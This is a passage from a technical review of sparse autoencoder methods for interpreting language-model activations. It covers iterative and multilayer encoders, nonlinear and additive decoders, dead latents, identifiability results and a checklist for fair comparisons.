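It computes what the current code leaves unexplained, takes the dot product of that remainder with each atom, and uses the results to correct the latents. Starting from zero, the code in the example becomes $(1.5, 0, 0)$, $(1.5, 0.75, 0)$, $(1.88, 0.75, 0)$, $(1.88, 0.94, 0)$ and, after five steps, $(1.97, 0.94, 0)$. The first step gives the same answer as the one-layer encoder, and the second activates the missing latent.

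Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the number of steps at five and learn the matrices. Each step computes

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\left(S z^{(t-1)} + W(x - b)\right),$$

where AbsTopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative. The matrix $S$ takes the place of $I - W_d^\top W_d$ in the solver, whose off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between atoms with their signs reversed. It has a row and a column for every latent, which becomes a problem in wide dictionaries: with 65,536 latents, a full $S$ has 4.3 billion entries.

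*Matching pursuit* picks the atom with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, so it chooses latents one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this procedure in an SAE called MP-SAE. David Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* compares it to a top-k encoder that selects its latents in series and lets the number of active latents vary between activations. The search stops when the error falls below a threshold or the same latent is picked again, and a cap on the number of steps limits the running time. In the example, matching pursuit picks latent 1 with a value of 1.5 and then latent 2 with a value of 0.75. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the values of all the chosen latents after each pick, which here gives exactly 2 and 1.

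*Full optimisation* solves for the code of each activation from scratch, usually by minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty until the values stop changing. It can run on the frozen atoms of a trained SAE or alternate with updates to the atoms, in which case there is no trained encoder. Even full optimisation only approximates the best code with $k$ active latents, because finding that code is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a feasible time.

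The methods differ by up to two orders of magnitude in the computation they need. The table lists the number of operations for activations with 768 entries and a dictionary of 16,896 latents, the size O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2. The standard, multilayer and full-optimisation rows use their formulas, and the other rows count each multiply-add as two operations.

| Encoder | Operations per activation, including decoding (millions) |
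|---|---|
| Standard | 52 |
| Multilayer, 8,448 hidden units | 324 |
| Unrolled, five steps | 57 if the code skips zeros, 2,300 if not |
| Matching pursuit, 35 latents | about 900 |
| Full optimisation, 100 steps | 5,200 |

Serial methods also use a graphics processor less efficiently. In Mendoza-Smith (2026), *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a one-pass encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second, while orthogonal matching pursuit with 64 steps processed 13,000. At those speeds, a billion tokens take nine minutes with the one-pass encoder and 21 hours with pursuit. Mendoza-Smith recommends the one-pass encoder for live use and pursuit for offline analysis.

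A dictionary whose encoder takes a lot of compute to run can still be quick to build. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* describes a dictionary made of activations, where an activation is added as a new atom whenever matching pursuit with the existing atoms reconstructs it with too large an error. Building this dictionary takes 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which made the method practical for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

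### Early tests on artificial data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues first compared encoders on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 measurements and 3 active sources at a time. They scored each method by pairing its latents with the true sources and averaging the absolute correlations. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, the widest multilayer encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 sources, 200 measurements and 20 active. When they supplied the true atoms but not the codes, multilayer encoders again beat the standard encoder by nearly 10%, and optimising each code separately did best.

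The multilayer encoder's advantage mostly disappeared when the methods had to learn both atoms and codes, as they must on a real network. Its codes were only slightly better than the standard encoder's, although its atoms were about 10% better. Full sparse coding, which solves for each code while it learns the atoms, produced codes over 10% better than the other methods' codes. This lead shrank when some sources were much more common than others, which tends to be true of features in language models.

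O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. The multilayer encoder had a lower normalised error than the standard one (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active latents (31 against 36), but twice the share of dead latents (22% against 11%). The third dictionary used 100 steps of iterative optimisation and had an error of 0.070, with about 19 active latents after tiny values were set to zero.

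They then ran an automated interpretability test with GPT-4o on 500 random latents from each dictionary. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of GPT-4o's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The median F1 was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and about 0.6 for each of the others.

This is a large difference, but the baselines look weak. On an even mix of active and inactive passages, a judge that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67. O'Neill and colleagues think the iterative method did badly because they had not tuned its training, but they don't explain why the multilayer encoder beat the standard SAE. They tested one layer of one small model and used an L1 penalty rather than a top-k or JumpReLU step. The result still shows that a multilayer encoder can produce latents that are easy to describe.

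### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is the bottleneck

A better encoder cannot make up for badly learned atoms. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data, froze their atoms, and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a fast iterative solver. Recovery of the true features hardly improved, whether the solver started from zero or from the SAE's own code. When they gave the same solver the true atoms, recovery was nearly perfect at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features. The problem was the SAEs' learned atoms, which pointed in substantially wrong directions.

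Solving for each code during training gave better atoms, but only in small problems. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples, while more data did not close the gap for SAEs. With 10,000 features, the score fell to about 0.3. Gains on real activations were small. In eight text classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on the method's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for a top-k SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations.

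Experiments by Nelson and colleagues help explain when a better solver is useful. They trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and measured how far the runs agreed on which latents were active, dividing the size of the overlap by the size of the union. On artificial data with random atoms, ordinary top-k SAEs scored 0.11, and replacing their encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit raised this only to 0.17. Allowing negative latents, which suited data whose true codes had both signs, made the atoms much more consistent between runs. Replacing the encoders then raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.91. A five-step encoder reached 0.997 when it was trained together with its atoms and the training penalized overlap between atoms.

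On real activations, allowing negative latents again made the atoms more consistent between runs, but the stronger encoder made them less consistent. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder cut the error from 0.179 to 0.148, the lowest of the four designs, but agreement between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38. On the image model DINOv2, agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.36. The Pythia latents were also no better than those of an ordinary top-k SAE at detecting known concepts, and they were worse at removing misleading cues from a classifier. Nelson and colleagues blame difficulties in optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations are not exact sparse sums, so many codes fit about equally well and a flexible encoder can produce more of them. Nelson and colleagues proved that this can happen with some dictionaries, where any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well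 but sometimes activates different latents.

Mendoza-Smith found larger benefits from replacing the encoder, though in an unusual dictionary, the expander SAE, whose atoms each have only a few nonzero entries in fixed random positions. With seven nonzero entries per atom, the decoder for Qwen2.5-3B had 293 times fewer learned values than a standard one. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the atoms frozen, raised the cross-entropy recovered from 0.828 to 0.901 for Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 for Llama 3.2 1B. This closed about half of the gap to a full-sized standard SAE for Qwen and about a third for Llama.

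These encoders were unusually limited because an expander SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, so each latent's value depended on only seven of the activation's 2,048 entries. Pursuit gained only 0.003 to 0.007 on ordinary dictionaries with a similar number of stored values, but those had at most 816 latents, so their atoms didn't have to overlap as much. Mendoza-Smith also measured effects on the model's predictions, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery of known features. A better code can improve the model's predictions even when the atoms don't match any true feature.

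The strongest evidence for iterative encoding on real activations comes from Vafaii and colleagues, whose method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder. It gives each latent a probability of being on and updates these probabilities over several steps, during which active latents suppress others whose atoms overlap theirs in the same direction. On artificial data, removing these interactions made the learned atoms worse, and the damage grew with the overlap. Better codes during training can therefore produce better atoms, although improving the codes after training helps little if the atoms are bad.

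On Gemma 2 2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND's best single latent for each concept classified text with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. Its lead was larger on RAVEL (0.827 against 0.748), which tests whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity without altering the others. But a second iterative method, which updated its atoms with a standard optimiser, scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the one-pass SAEs, so iteration alone does not explain BeFOND's results. BeFOND's rule for updating atoms compensates for how rarely some latents are active, and this may matter as much as the codes.

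Running pursuit on a trained SAE's frozen atoms takes little compute to test and may improve reconstruction, but it is unlikely to turn poor latents into good ones. A stronger encoder is more likely to do so if it is used during training. Lower error alone doesn't justify the change, because the new latents should also be stable between runs and do better on tasks that reconstruction does not directly reward. Sometimes better latents come with worse reconstruction. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* used image SAEs whose encoder also took in neighbouring patches, and the latents matched concepts better although reconstruction of fine spatial detail got worse.

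### Features that the model cannot read

The main objection to strong encoders, which predates all of these experiments, is that they can find features the network itself cannot access. Bricken and colleagues raised this concern about classical iterative methods, several of which they tried before settling on the SAE. They argued that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the network is certainly not doing it.

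Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply Garg and colleagues' results on linear readout to a million features with 100 active at a time. They estimate that, ignoring constant factors, an unrestricted solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features, while linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. If such a model held that many features, an iterative encoder might recover them all, while a single neuron in the next layer could read many of them only with large errors.

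O'Neill and colleagues reply that the restriction to one layer is too strict, because the activations result from many rounds of attention and feedforward computation. They also cite their multilayer encoder's high F1 scores as evidence that interpretability does not require a simple encoder. Neither point fully answers the objection. Earlier computation determines which features the model can build, but the objection is about what later layers can use. A latent can also be easy to describe without the model using it.

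A better reply is that the later layers can also compute more than one affine map and a ReLU can. No single neuron can compute latent 1 in the three-atom example exactly, but the neurons of one layer could compute the two parts of $|x_2|$, and a neuron in the next layer could use them to compute the latent. The NP-hardness argument is weak for a similar reason, because practical encoders don't solve the exact problem either. Five unrolled steps involve little computation compared with the dozens of layers in a large model. The objection is stronger near the end of a network, where few layers remain, and against solvers that run for hundreds of steps.

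The linear decoder also limits which latents a strong encoder is likely to learn. Suppose that two features $A$ and $B$ are each on or off and contribute $d_A$ and $d_B$ to the activation. A multilayer encoder could compute whether exactly one of them is present, which no single neuron can do. But a linear decoder gives each latent one fixed atom, and this latent would need $d_A$ on some inputs and $d_B$ on others. It would therefore reconstruct badly, and training would be unlikely to keep it. A latent for "both present" is a greater risk because, with the atom $d_A + d_B$, it replaces two active latents with one. The sparsity rule favors this even if the network never treats the pair as a unit. Standard encoders can also learn such latents, but a stronger encoder can detect more complicated combinations.

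Interventions provide more direct evidence. BeFOND's score on RAVEL shows that changing latents found by an iterative method can selectively change the model's behaviour, so at least some of the dictionary's atoms are directions that affect later layers. The score does not show that the model computes the same latent values.

### What the linear decoder preserves

With a linear decoder, the reconstruction is a sum of contributions from each latent, each contribution has a separate effect on a linear readout, and each latent has a fixed steering direction, whichever encoder supplies the latent values. Once someone has chosen a latent and the size of the change, steering with its atom doesn't involve the encoder.

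More accurate codes can even make edits cleaner. Suppose we remove latent 1's contribution from the activation $2d_1 + d_2$. With the correct code, this leaves $d_2$, and encoding the result gives latent 2 the value 1, as before. The one-layer encoder, however, gave latent 1 the value 1.5 and missed latent 2. Subtracting $1.5\,d_1$ leaves $(0, 0.87)$, for which the same encoder gives latent 2 the value 0.75. Removing latent 1 therefore appears to turn latent 2 on, although the second feature was already present in the original activation.

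A stronger encoder makes it harder to explain why a latent is active. The direction that raises the latent depends on the activation, and tracing the latent's value back to earlier layers requires going through the encoder's nonlinear steps. Matching pursuit still offers a partial explanation, because each latent it picks had the largest dot product with the part of the activation that earlier picks left unexplained. The hidden units of a multilayer encoder don't offer this kind of explanation, and they may need interpreting themselves.

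## Using a small neural network as the decoder

If the decoder is a neural network $g$, so that $\hat{x} = g(z)$, the reconstruction is in general no longer a sum of fixed atoms. With one hidden layer of $h$ units, the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Each hidden unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the latent values. It multiplies its own fixed vector, a column of $W_2$, by the result and adds the scaled vector to the reconstruction. These fixed vectors belong to the hidden units, so a latent no longer has its own atom.

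### Bending a latent's path without mixing latents

A decoder can be nonlinear without mixing latents. In an *additive curved decoder*, $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i g_i(z_i)$ with $g_i(0) = 0$, each latent contributes along its own curve, and the decoder sums these contributions. A network with one hidden layer has this form if each hidden unit receives input from only one latent.

In the earlier example of the circle of radius one, a single latent with seven hidden units can trace a path of seven straight segments. If the path is a regular seven-sided polygon with its corners on the circle, and the encoder picks the nearest point on it, the mean squared error is about 0.5%, compared with 6.4% for seven atoms with one active at a time. But the decoder stores seven vectors for this latent instead of one, so giving every latent seven hidden units makes the decoder about seven times as large.

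Latents can interact when a hidden unit receives input from several of them. Suppose a unit with output vector $v$ receives $z_1 + z_2 - 1$. If only one of the two latents is active, with value 1, the unit outputs zero. If both have value 1, it adds $v$ to the reconstruction, and switching off either latent removes all of $v$. A network with many such units can give each combination of latents its own correction. But a unit that receives input from many latents and stays above zero on all the data acts linearly, so its output can be split into a separate contribution from each latent. How far a trained network departs from additivity therefore has to be measured.

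The additive form suits activations that are sums of points on separate curves, like the synthetic data on which Bhalla and colleagues tested linear SAEs. The general form also covers features that change one another's representation. Polynomial decoders, which add products of latents to a linear decoder, allow more limited interactions.

### Deep sparse autoencoders on GPT-2

In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham (2025) trained dictionaries with general nonlinear decoders on activations after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Abraham's "deep SAE" has one or more dense ReLU layers on each side of a top-k sparse layer, so both the encoder and the decoder are nonlinear. Abraham subtracted the mean of each activation's entries, divided the activation by its length, and then trained on 7.5 billion tokens.

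The first experiment compared a standard SAE with a deep one that had a single dense layer on each side of the latents. Both had 12,288 latents. The deep SAE had lower reconstruction error at equal $k$. Abraham found this unsurprising because the deep design can represent more functions. A dense layer of 1,536 units can pass any vector of 768 entries through unchanged if it uses two units per entry, one for the positive part and one for the negative, so a deep SAE with such layers can copy any standard one.

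To compare interpretability in the second experiment, Abraham trained three SAEs with 24,576 latents and $k = 128$, with zero, one and two dense layers on each side. EleutherAI's automated pipeline scored them on detection (identifying passages that activate a latent) and fuzzing (identifying the words that activate it). Both deep SAEs scored slightly higher than the standard one on detection and no lower on fuzzing.

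Abraham argues that interpretable latents in a deep SAE are unexpected if superposition fully explains why SAEs work. If features are directions that one linear map can separate, extra dense layers should jumble them again. But Abraham also suggests a linear explanation, in which the encoder's dense layers group features that occur together and the decoder's dense layers separate them. Because a deep SAE can also copy an ordinary linear dictionary, its interpretable latents are weak evidence against superposition.

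The scores are also hard to compare. Deeper SAEs had more dead latents, which Abraham defined as latents that had not activated in the last 1.5 million inputs. A commenter who works on EleutherAI's tools pointed out that the pipeline drops dead latents, so each score covers only the remaining ones. For this reason, Abraham does not claim that either design is more interpretable. The commenter also suspected that random inactive passages make the test too easy. A latent for a word in one particular context can be mistaken for a latent for the word in general, because random passages rarely contain the word. This flaw could favour deep encoders, since they can compute more complicated conditions than standard ones.

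Abraham did not test whether the reconstructions preserve GPT-2's predictions, or whether removing a deep latent changes the model's behaviour predictably. The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that latents that pass through a nonlinear decoder can be about as easy to describe as ordinary ones.

### Preventing dead latents

A dead latent never activates, so the reconstruction loss gives its weights no gradient and training does not revive it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a standard SAE with two latents and two features, where only one feature is active at a time. Latent 1 responds to both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while latent 2 is dead. All gradients are zero at this point, so training can stay there even though a perfect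 solution exists.

Abraham considered dead latents the biggest technical problem of the project. The post and its comments describe several remedies:

- Abraham initialized the decoder matrices from the encoder matrices and kept the columns of every decoder matrix at length one, including those that feed hidden layers. The length constraint reduced dead latents and made training more stable, particularly in deeper SAEs.
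- In the first experiment, Abraham resampled dead latents, which means resetting their weights, but only in the standard SAE.
- "Activation decay" penalizes the mean square of the latent values. All three SAEs in the interpretability comparison used it, with a coefficient of 0.001.
- The commenter reported success with two other optimizers, Muon and Signum, and with a schedule that starts with a large $k$ and lowers it during training.
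- The commenter also stacked up to five top-k layers in a dictionary for TinyStories-8M, a very small language model. More layers meant more dead latents, but a somewhat lower learning rate brought the share down to about 3% without hurting performance.
- Abraham later added a small penalty on the spread of the latents' average inputs, measured before the top-k rule, and wrote that this had almost eliminated the problem.

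The last remedy suggests that some latents were inactive because their inputs were, on average, well below the others', so they were almost never among the $k$ largest that the top-k rule keeps. Bringing the averages closer together gives each latent a chance to activate and receive gradients. Abraham reported these later fixes in a discussion below the post and did not repeat the interpretability comparison with them.

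### Matching the number of weights

The three SAEs in the interpretability comparison had the same number of latents but very different numbers of weights. The table leaves out offsets, and its last column gives how many latents a standard SAE with the same number of weights would have.

| Dense layers per side | Layer sizes between input and output | Weights (millions) | Latents in a standard SAE of equal size |
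|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,576 | 37.7 | 24,576 |
| 1 | 1,536; 24,576; 1,536 | 77.9 | 50,688 |
| 2 | 1,536; 3,072; 24,576; 3,072; 1,536 | 162.8 | 105,984 |

Nearly all the extra weights come from the width of the dense layers next to the sparse layer. In the standard SAE, each latent has 768 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights. In the deep SAEs, each latent has 1,536 or 3,072 of each. The remaining dense matrices add only 2.4 million weights in total with one layer per side and 11.8 million with two.

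A lower error at equal $k$ could thus come from the nonlinearity or from the additional weights. Dense layers of 768 units would almost remove this confound, because adding one to the encoder and one to the decoder raises the total number of weights by only 3%, to 38.9 million. Alternatively, a deep SAE with layers of 1,536 units could match the standard SAE's size by having 11,520 latents. Abraham suggested a comparison of this second kind but did not run it.

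The commenter's stacked dictionary shows why such controls matter. Going from one sparse layer to five cut the unexplained variance by 84%, but making a single layer five times as wide, with five times as many active latents, gave similar gains.

Even with equal weight counts, the comparison would not isolate the decoder's effect, because a deep SAE also has a stronger encoder. The result could partly repeat what O'Neill and colleagues found with a multilayer encoder and a linear decoder. Abraham tried that design early on but set it aside because interpretable latents would be more surprising with dense layers in both the encoder and the decoder.

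*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) separated the effects of nonlinear encoders and nonlinear decoders in ordinary autoencoders, which compress data into a few values that need not be sparse. A linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder did nearly as well as a fully nonlinear autoencoder, while a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder fitted poorly. With $d$ latent values, a linear decoder can only produce points in a flat $d$-dimensional subspace, however good the encoder is. This limit is looser in a sparse dictionary because different inputs use different atoms, so the decoder may account for a smaller share of the gain from nonlinearity.

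### Why L0 stops measuring simplicity

An unrestricted nonlinear decoder can reconstruct a dataset perfectly from a single latent by using the latent's value as an index into a lookup table of stored activations. A latent with a million distinguishable values carries about 20 bits ($\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$), enough to index a million activations. L0 is then 1, but the latent explains nothing, because neighbouring values need not have anything in common. A linear dictionary would need a separate latent for every activation to achieve the same L0 and reconstruction.

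A small decoder can't act as a lookup table that maps values of one latent to a million activations. As that latent changes while the others stay fixed, the input to each hidden unit in a one-layer ReLU decoder changes at a constant rate, so each unit switches on or off at most once. The reconstruction moves in a straight line between switches, so with $h$ hidden units it traces at most $h + 1$ straight segments. A path through a million activations, no three of them on a line, needs about a million segments and therefore about a million hidden units. Each unit has 768 output weights, so the decoder would contain roughly as many numbers as the lookup table.

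Abraham's decoder with one hidden layer of 1,536 units allows at most 1,537 segments per latent. In the decoder with hidden layers of 3,072 and 1,536 units, this limit rises to about 4.7 million, because the input to each unit in the second layer is itself a path of up to 3,073 segments and may cross zero once on each. Training is unlikely to find a solution that complicated, but the weights no longer rule it out as clearly, so a small decoder used for this purpose should be shallow as well as narrow.

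Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length as an alternative to L0. They imagine sending activations to someone else by transmitting the latent values for each activation and, once, the decoder. If each active value takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, the code for one activation takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

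bits, because each active latent needs a value and a label. For an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 with $L_0 = 65$, $D = 25{,}000$ and $B = 7$, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The formula penalizes dictionaries that lower L0 by becoming extremely wide, because $\log_2 D$ grows.

Counting bits doesn't fully deal with nonlinear decoders, though. Abraham's three large SAEs all have a code length of about 2,760 bits by this formula, because they have the same $L_0$ and $D$. Ayonrinde and colleagues also count the bits needed to send the decoder, but these are spread over the whole dataset. At 16 bits per weight, the largest of Abraham's decoders takes about 1.3 billion bits, or 0.17 bits per token over 7.5 billion tokens, compared with 0.04 for a linear decoder. Both are negligible next to a code of about 2,760 bits.

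The precision $B$ matters more when the decoder is nonlinear. In a linear decoder, a small rounding error in a latent value causes a proportionally small error along one atom, so extra digits are of little use. In a nonlinear decoder, a tiny change in a latent value can change the reconstruction a lot, so the later digits can store information. If rounding the latent values to 7 bits barely changes the error of a linear SAE but greatly increases that of a deep one, their codes are not equally simple.

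Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement, *independent additivity*, that compression alone does not impose. It means that people can understand each latent separately and explain several active latents by combining their separate explanations. They argue that without it, someone interpreting the dictionary would have to consider far too many combinations of latents. They list nonlinear decoders as the only architecture in their comparison that fails the requirement. Decoders that mix latents do fail it, but a decoder that applies a separate curve to each latent and adds the results meets it.

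### Many sets of latents fit equally well

If several sets of latents reconstruct the activations equally well, we cannot tell from low error which set, if any, matches the network's features. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so we cannot determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately from any number of tosses.

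Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, ICA can recover them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it cannot do so if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function and the data are independent samples. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes one consequence: for any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, some function of both is independent of $x_1$, so any observed variable could count as a source if independence were the only criterion.

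Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, describe how to construct alternative solutions from two independent latents, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They convert each latent to a standard normal variable, rotate the pair, and convert back. The new latents are also independent and uniformly distributed. A 45° rotation turns the pair $(0.5, 0.9)$ into $(0.18, 0.82)$. Raising only the first original latent, to 0.7, gives $(0.30, 0.90)$, so both new latents change. A nonlinear decoder can undo this transformation before it reconstructs the data. Both versions then have the same reconstruction and the same distribution of latents, but at most one can match the true sources.

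In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that any independent latents with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new latents that have the same distribution but each depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate the factors behind the images. They found that random seeds and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

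The theorem does not directly cover sparse dictionaries, whose latents are exactly zero on most inputs and so have no density. Sparsity rules out the rotation above, which would turn many zeros into nonzero values, but it leaves some freedom when two latents are active together. One example is a twist inside a disc in the $(z_1, z_2)$ plane where both values are positive. The twist rotates points near the centre most and leaves the edge in place. No latent becomes active or inactive, so L0 stays the same, and a sufficiently flexible decoder can undo the twist. A linear or additive curved decoder cannot in general, because each original latent value inside the disc depends jointly on both new ones.

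Linear dictionaries are not fully identifiable either. Tang and colleagues show that a standard SAE with more latents than features has many solutions with near-zero loss, some of which recover none of the true features. Their remedy, feature anchoring, fixes some of the learned directions to known ones. A general nonlinear decoder makes the problem worse by adding more freedom.

### Restrictions that make the latents identifiable

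Restricting the decoder or using extra information about the latents can remove the freedom to fit the same data with different latents. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that rely on the order of the data in time, or on an additional observed variable that changes the distribution of the sources. Text is also ordered, so a method for activations might use that order. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead limits which sources can affect which outputs.

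*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) also makes the decoder sparse. Each data entry can depend on only a few latents, though all latents can be active at once. The main condition is that every latent has at least two "anchor" entries that depend on it alone, and in the same way. A latent's anchors can be found from the data because they vary together more strongly than they do with other entries. Under some further conditions on the covariances, the latents are identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. In a test with seven data entries and two correlated latents, the method recovered both latents, while an ordinary variational autoencoder recovered only one fairly well.

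This guarantee does not extend to the dictionaries discussed here, because it requires two anchors per latent, meaning two entries of the activation that respond to that latent and no other. A dictionary with 24,576 latents would need 49,152 such entries, but GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768. Even a dictionary with 384 latents would need all 768 entries to be anchors, which is unlikely because features in superposition share entries.

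Additive decoders come closer. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that they can recover the true latents, even if those latents are not independent. The reason is easiest to see with two. Suppose the data are $x = f_1(s_1) + f_2(s_2)$, and an additive decoder with latents $z_1$ and $z_2$ reconstructs them perfectly. Each true latent $s_i$ is then some function of $z_1$ and $z_2$. Because the learned decoder is additive, the mixed second derivative of $x$ with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$ is zero. Written in terms of the true latents, this means

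$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[f_i''(s_i)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_1}\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_2} + f_i'(s_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 s_i}{\partial z_1\,\partial z_2}\right] = 0 .$$

If the four vectors $f_1'$, $f_2'$, $f_1''$ and $f_2''$ are linearly independent, each coefficient must be zero. At every point, $s_1$ therefore depends on at most one of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and so does $s_2$. This result requires curvature, because if the true decoder is linear, the $f_i''$ are zero and the equation allows mixtures such as $s_1 = z_1 + z_2$.

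The full theorem allows blocks of several latents and recovers each block up to an invertible transformation. It requires perfect reconstruction, the correct number of latents, and the linear independence condition above to hold at every point. To match the same latents everywhere, the possible latent values must also form one connected region, and each block's function must give different outputs for different inputs.

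Lachapelle and colleagues compared additive and unrestricted decoders on images of two balls. In the simplest version, each ball only moved up and down, and no training image showed both balls in the upper half. Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images well, but the additive ones matched the true heights better, scoring 91.5 on average against 70.6 out of 100. On images with both balls high, the additive decoders scored 89.5 and the unrestricted ones 73.7. Additivity helps with unseen combinations because each ball's contribution to the image is the same whatever the other ball does. However, an additive decoder can't represent one ball hiding another.

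Sparse dictionaries violate the theorem's conditions in two ways. The theorem requires at least two activation entries per latent, which limits GPT-2 Small, with its 768-dimensional activations, to 384 latents. It also assumes that the latent values fill a region with volume, but sparse codes lie in lower-dimensional subspaces where most coordinates are zero. A similar result for each fixed set of active latents is plausible, because 128 active latents give 256 derivative vectors, which could be linearly independent in 768 dimensions. Lachapelle and colleagues did not prove such a result or show that the latents would match across sets. Still, additivity is a reasonable default for a nonlinear decoder because it removes much of the freedom that makes general decoders ambiguous.

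Other proofs restrict the shape of the decoder and the distribution of the latents. Manring and Huang require a very smooth decoder, which rules out ReLU networks, and independent latents whose distribution has a kink, such as the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. They also exclude SAEs, because their theorem does not allow more latents than data entries. An earlier result by Kivva and colleagues, as summarized by Manring and Huang, covers piecewise linear decoders, such as ReLU networks, if the latents are independent and follow mixtures of Gaussians. Sparse latents that are exactly zero on most inputs do not fit that assumption.

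### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Change the encoder and decoder separately. Train all four combinations of standard and multilayer encoders with linear and nonlinear decoders. Only the difference between decoders with the same type of encoder measures what the nonlinear decoder adds.

2. Match the number of weights as well as the number of latents. Use dense layers no wider than the activation, or give the linear dictionary more latents. Report training compute too, since deeper networks may need more of it.

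3. Compare errors at the same L0 and the same precision. Round the latent values to a fixed number of bits, or add a little noise to them, and measure the error again. For a nonlinear decoder, also report the number and width of the hidden layers.

4. Control the scale of the latents. If training uses an L1 penalty, a multilayer decoder can shrink the latent values and compensate with larger weights in any later layer. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) adds a penalty on the squared weights to prevent this, and a top-k rule avoids the problem.

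5. Apply the same remedies for dead latents to every dictionary, and report how many latents survive. If the shares differ a lot, retrain with fewer latents or better settings before comparing interpretability scores.

6. Include additive curved decoders and stronger linear baselines, such as block-sparse dictionaries. In the image model InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that a single block covered every orientation of a curve, which ordinary SAE latents split into narrow ranges. If a general decoder does no better than an additive curved one, there is no reason to accept interaction terms.

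7. Train each design with several random seeds and compare which latents are active on the same inputs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies seed dependence in five kinds of linear SAE, so the linear baseline needs this check too. Agreement between seeds does not prove that the latents are correct, but disagreement means that reconstruction has not determined them.

8. Make the interpretability test harder. Use inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and weight each latent's score by how often it is active, so that a few frequent latents that respond to many unrelated things cannot hide behind thousands of rare, clean ones.

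9. Hold out some combinations of latents. Remove from training the inputs on which certain pairs are active together, and then measure the error on those inputs. A decoder that has memorized corrections for particular combinations should do worse on new ones than an additive decoder with similar error on the training data.

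## Adding products of latents to a linear decoder

A decoder can let latents interact without becoming a general neural network by keeping the weighted sum of atoms and adding terms for products of latent values. The product $z_1 z_2$ is zero unless both latents are active, so a product term changes the reconstruction only when the two occur together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) built a decoder of this kind for language models in *PolySAE* and kept the standard encoder. Their main example is "Starbucks", which they describe as a combination of a latent for "star" and a latent for "coffee" that refers to a brand, a meaning neither latent has on its own.

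### How PolySAE computes products

The decoder first projects the latent values onto a shorter list of numbers, $h = U^\top z$. The matrix $U$ has one row for each latent and, in the four models tested, as many columns as the activation has entries (768 for GPT-2 Small). The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_d + C_1 h + \lambda_2\, C_2\,(h_{1:R_2})^2 + \lambda_3\, C_3\,(h_{1:R_3})^3 ,$$

where $h_{1:R}$ means the first $R$ entries of $h$ and the powers apply to each entry separately.

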